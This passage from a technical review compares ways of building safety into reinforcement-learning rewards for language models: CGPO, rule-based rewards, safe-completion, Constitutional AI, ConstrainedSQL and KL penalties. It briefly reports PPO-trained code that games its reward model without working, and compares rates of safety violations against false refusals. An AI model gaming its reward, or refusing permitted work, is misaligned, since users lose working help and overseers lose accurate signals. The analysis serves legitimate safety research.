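No version of CGPO met the strict limit. CRPG, the version with the convergence theorem, had the highest rate of safety violations in the table and the lowest rate of false refusals. CODPO had the opposite pattern. The choice of optimiser therefore determined the trade-off between violations and false refusals, although an explicit threshold is supposed to do that.

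The benefit of the judges is much clearer in programming. PPO produced code that scored well with its reward model but almost never worked. When the researchers removed all the judges from CRPG, its programming scores also collapsed after about 180 steps. They reported this test only for coding and mathematics, where programs do the checking, so it doesn't show how much the safety judge contributed. PPO also used a single reward model for all tasks, so it differed from CGPO in more than the constraints. Meta's researchers ran the experiment on mostly public data, and it doesn't show whether Meta trained a released model this way.

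### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI has published a reward formula that includes safety as an extra term. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted more control than human rankings offered. In one of their experiments, for messages about self-harm, some annotators preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

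Their method begins with two policies written by people. The content policy defines the categories of unsafe request, and the behaviour policy says how the model should respond to each category: with a brief refusal, with a more sympathetic refusal, or by complying. The researchers break these policies into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true of a response. The total reward is

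R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model that ignores safety. The method uses between 18 and 23 terms, depending on the kind of response the policy asks for.

The researchers fit the weights to example responses instead of setting them by hand. For each prompt, they generate several responses of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws and one response that contains the forbidden content. They then fit the weights so that the total reward ranks these responses in the right order. If the resulting model behaves badly, they can change the set-up and fit the weights again.

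Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. The method needs a capable grader, since the smallest one judged 44 per cent of the statements correctly and the largest 94 per cent.

Training maximises the average of R_total, with weights that stay fixed during the run. R_total can rank the example responses correctly and still misrank responses the model writes later. Suppose the rules add 2 points to a refusal and subtract 2 from a harmful answer, and the helpfulness model scores them 1 and 4. The refusal totals 3 and the harmful answer 2. If the model later writes a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 6, that answer totals 4 and beats the refusal, and the weights don't increase in response.

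OpenAI has disclosed that it uses rule-based rewards in its training, not just in experiments. The notice for OpenAI's online event *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule Based Rewards* dates this use to the launch of GPT-4.

### Safe-completion training

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different reward, which it had used for GPT-5. Safe-completion training judges the response rather than the request, so the model can give partial help with a question that has both harmless and harmful uses. One grader scores safety s and another scores helpfulness h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

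R = h · s.

A response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, whereas in a weighted sum enough helpfulness could outweigh the harm. CGPO's score has the same form, except that its judges give only 0 or 1.

OpenAI calls the safety part a constraint, but the product still allows trade-offs between intermediate scores. A response with h = 1 and s = 0.8 earns 0.8, more than a fully safe response with h = 0.7. The formula also sets no limit on how many responses may have a low s.

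### Training on written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. A language model compares pairs of responses according to written principles. These comparisons and human judgements of helpfulness are used to train a preference model, and reinforcement learning then maximises the score that the preference model assigns. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes the usual result as a scalar reward that combines helpfulness and harmlessness.

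The principles are easy to read, but how the two goals are weighed against each other is hidden in the preference model. Mu and colleagues also object that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. Written principles therefore specify which of two responses should be preferred, but the rate of harmful responses depends on how training turns out.

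### Fixed sums in GRPO

According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, fixed reward weights set by hand are common in training large models. One project it describes scored replies for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and gave all four a weight of 1. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a reply that scores 0 on safety and 1 on the rest gets 3 points, more than the 2.8 for a fully safe reply that scores 0.6 on the rest.

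*MR. Judge* (2025), which trains a model to compare responses to questions about images, uses GRPO with the reward

R = 0.9 · R_accuracy + 0.1 · R_format.

Both parts are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weight of 0.1 doesn't determine how often the format will be right. Because of the standardisation described earlier, it doesn't determine how strongly format counts during training either.

### ConstrainedSQL: a rate instead of a weight

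ConstrainedSQL, a joint project of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, turns requirements of this kind into constraints. Chen and colleagues trained models to translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language. The reward is 1 if the query returns the correct result and 0 otherwise. Five constraints must each hold at least 95 per cent of the time: the response has the right format, the query runs, the response is long enough, the final answer makes up 25 to 75 per cent of the response, and the query makes up enough of the final answer. A program can check all five. GRPO updates the model, and an ordinary Lagrangian update adjusts the five multipliers.

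The accompanying theorem bounds the duality gap by (β + B + B‖λ‖₁)ν, where B bounds the scores. Like the similar bound given earlier, this one shrinks with the parametrisation gap ν. The proof tightens every constraint by Bν and takes the ideal policy for this stricter problem. A network that imitates this policy to within ν loses at most Bν on each constraint, so it still meets the original limits. Imitation lowers the reward by at most Bν and raises the KL penalty by at most βν. The tightening accounts for the remaining B‖λ‖₁ν, where ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the stricter problem's multipliers.

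To allow for this tightening, the theorem requires that some network exceed every 95 per cent threshold by more than Bν. No success rate can exceed 100 per cent, so with B = 1, ν must be below 0.05. The network must therefore be able to imitate any policy on any prompt almost perfectly, which nobody has shown for a real language model. Even with ν = 0.01, β = 0.1 and multipliers that add up to 2, the bound is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

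The measured gains are about the same size. Chen and colleagues retrained SQL-R1, an earlier method with hand-designed rewards, and compared it with ConstrainedSQL on three test sets, using models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. ConstrainedSQL was more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. Compared with SQL-R1's originally published scores, it was more accurate in five of the six and 1.2 points less accurate in the other. ConstrainedSQL matched or slightly improved on hand-designed rewards without a search for reward weights.

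These constraints concern the form of the output rather than harm. For example, a query that deletes a table would still meet the requirement that queries run. The same method could limit such queries, since a program can recognise a deletion command.

### The constraint that entered common practice

Developers have long limited one quantity explicitly, the distance from the reference model. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human preferences with a KL penalty whose strength changed during training:

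β ← β · ( 1 + 0.1 · e ), where e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2.

β rises when the model has moved further from the reference model than the target allows, and falls when it has stayed closer. This is a multiplier update with the KL divergence as the cost and the target as the threshold. Like the update in Safe RLHF, it changes the multiplier by a proportion of its current value, so β stays positive. The cut-off limits each change to 2 per cent, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

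A limit on KL divergence is easier to apply than a limit on harm because the developer can estimate the divergence from the trained and reference models' probabilities, without human labels or a learned cost model. But the limit only restricts how much the model changes, and a small change can still multiply a low harm rate.

Later recipes mostly simplified or dropped the adaptive coefficient. Llama 2 and the standard form of GRPO use a fixed β. CGPO returned to an explicit limit and set it separately for each task, with more freedom for mathematics and coding than for general chat. DeepSeek kept a KL penalty when it trained R1 in 2025. Mistral removed it from Magistral the same year because the model moved far from its starting point anyway and keeping a copy of the reference model used extra computation. DAPO, ByteDance's variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty either. In its later report on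 V3.2, DeepSeek recommends varying the penalty's strength by subject and says that mathematics may need little or no penalty.

Some developers still use the KL penalty, but others have dropped it. The penalty also helps the last iterate settle near a cost limit, so developers who remove it lose that benefit.

### Why developers might avoid multipliers

Xu and colleagues designed CGPO without multipliers because updating a policy and a multiplier together requires extensive tuning. However, CGPO has many settings of its own, including the weight, KL limit and number of samples for each task. Xu and colleagues hope to adapt the weights automatically in future, which is close to what a multiplier does.

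The extra computation that additional models require is also documented, since several academic methods exist mainly to avoid it, but we can only infer that it influences large developers. It seems a weak explanation, because developers evidently accept the extra computation when they expect a benefit. Rule-based rewards need a large grader, and CGPO used three reward models and several language models as judges.

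Large developers may also expect explicit constraints to improve little on well-tuned weights. This too is an inference, and the evidence is mixed. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022) compared several ways of limiting unwanted behaviour in conversational assistants. On two of three benchmarks, a simple quadratic penalty did nearly as well as minimax training, which adjusts its penalties as it learns. On one of those two, the quadratic penalty cut violations by 64 per cent while the reward fell only from 89.5 to 89.0. Minimax training had a clear advantage only on the third benchmark, which required finer control over several constraints. Adaptive multipliers had a stronger advantage in the GRPO driving experiment described earlier, but that experiment also had several competing constraints.

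Choosing a threshold is probably another obstacle, though this is also an inference. The policies that Mu and colleagues work from describe the right response to each kind of request, but not how often the model may get it wrong. To use a CMDP, someone would have to decide that, say, one in 10,000 responses to requests for advice on crime may be harmful, and then find a cost model accurate enough to measure that rate. A company may also be reluctant to write down a tolerated rate of harm that a court or newspaper could later quote. A weighted sum doesn't require anyone to choose a rate, although the finished model still has one.
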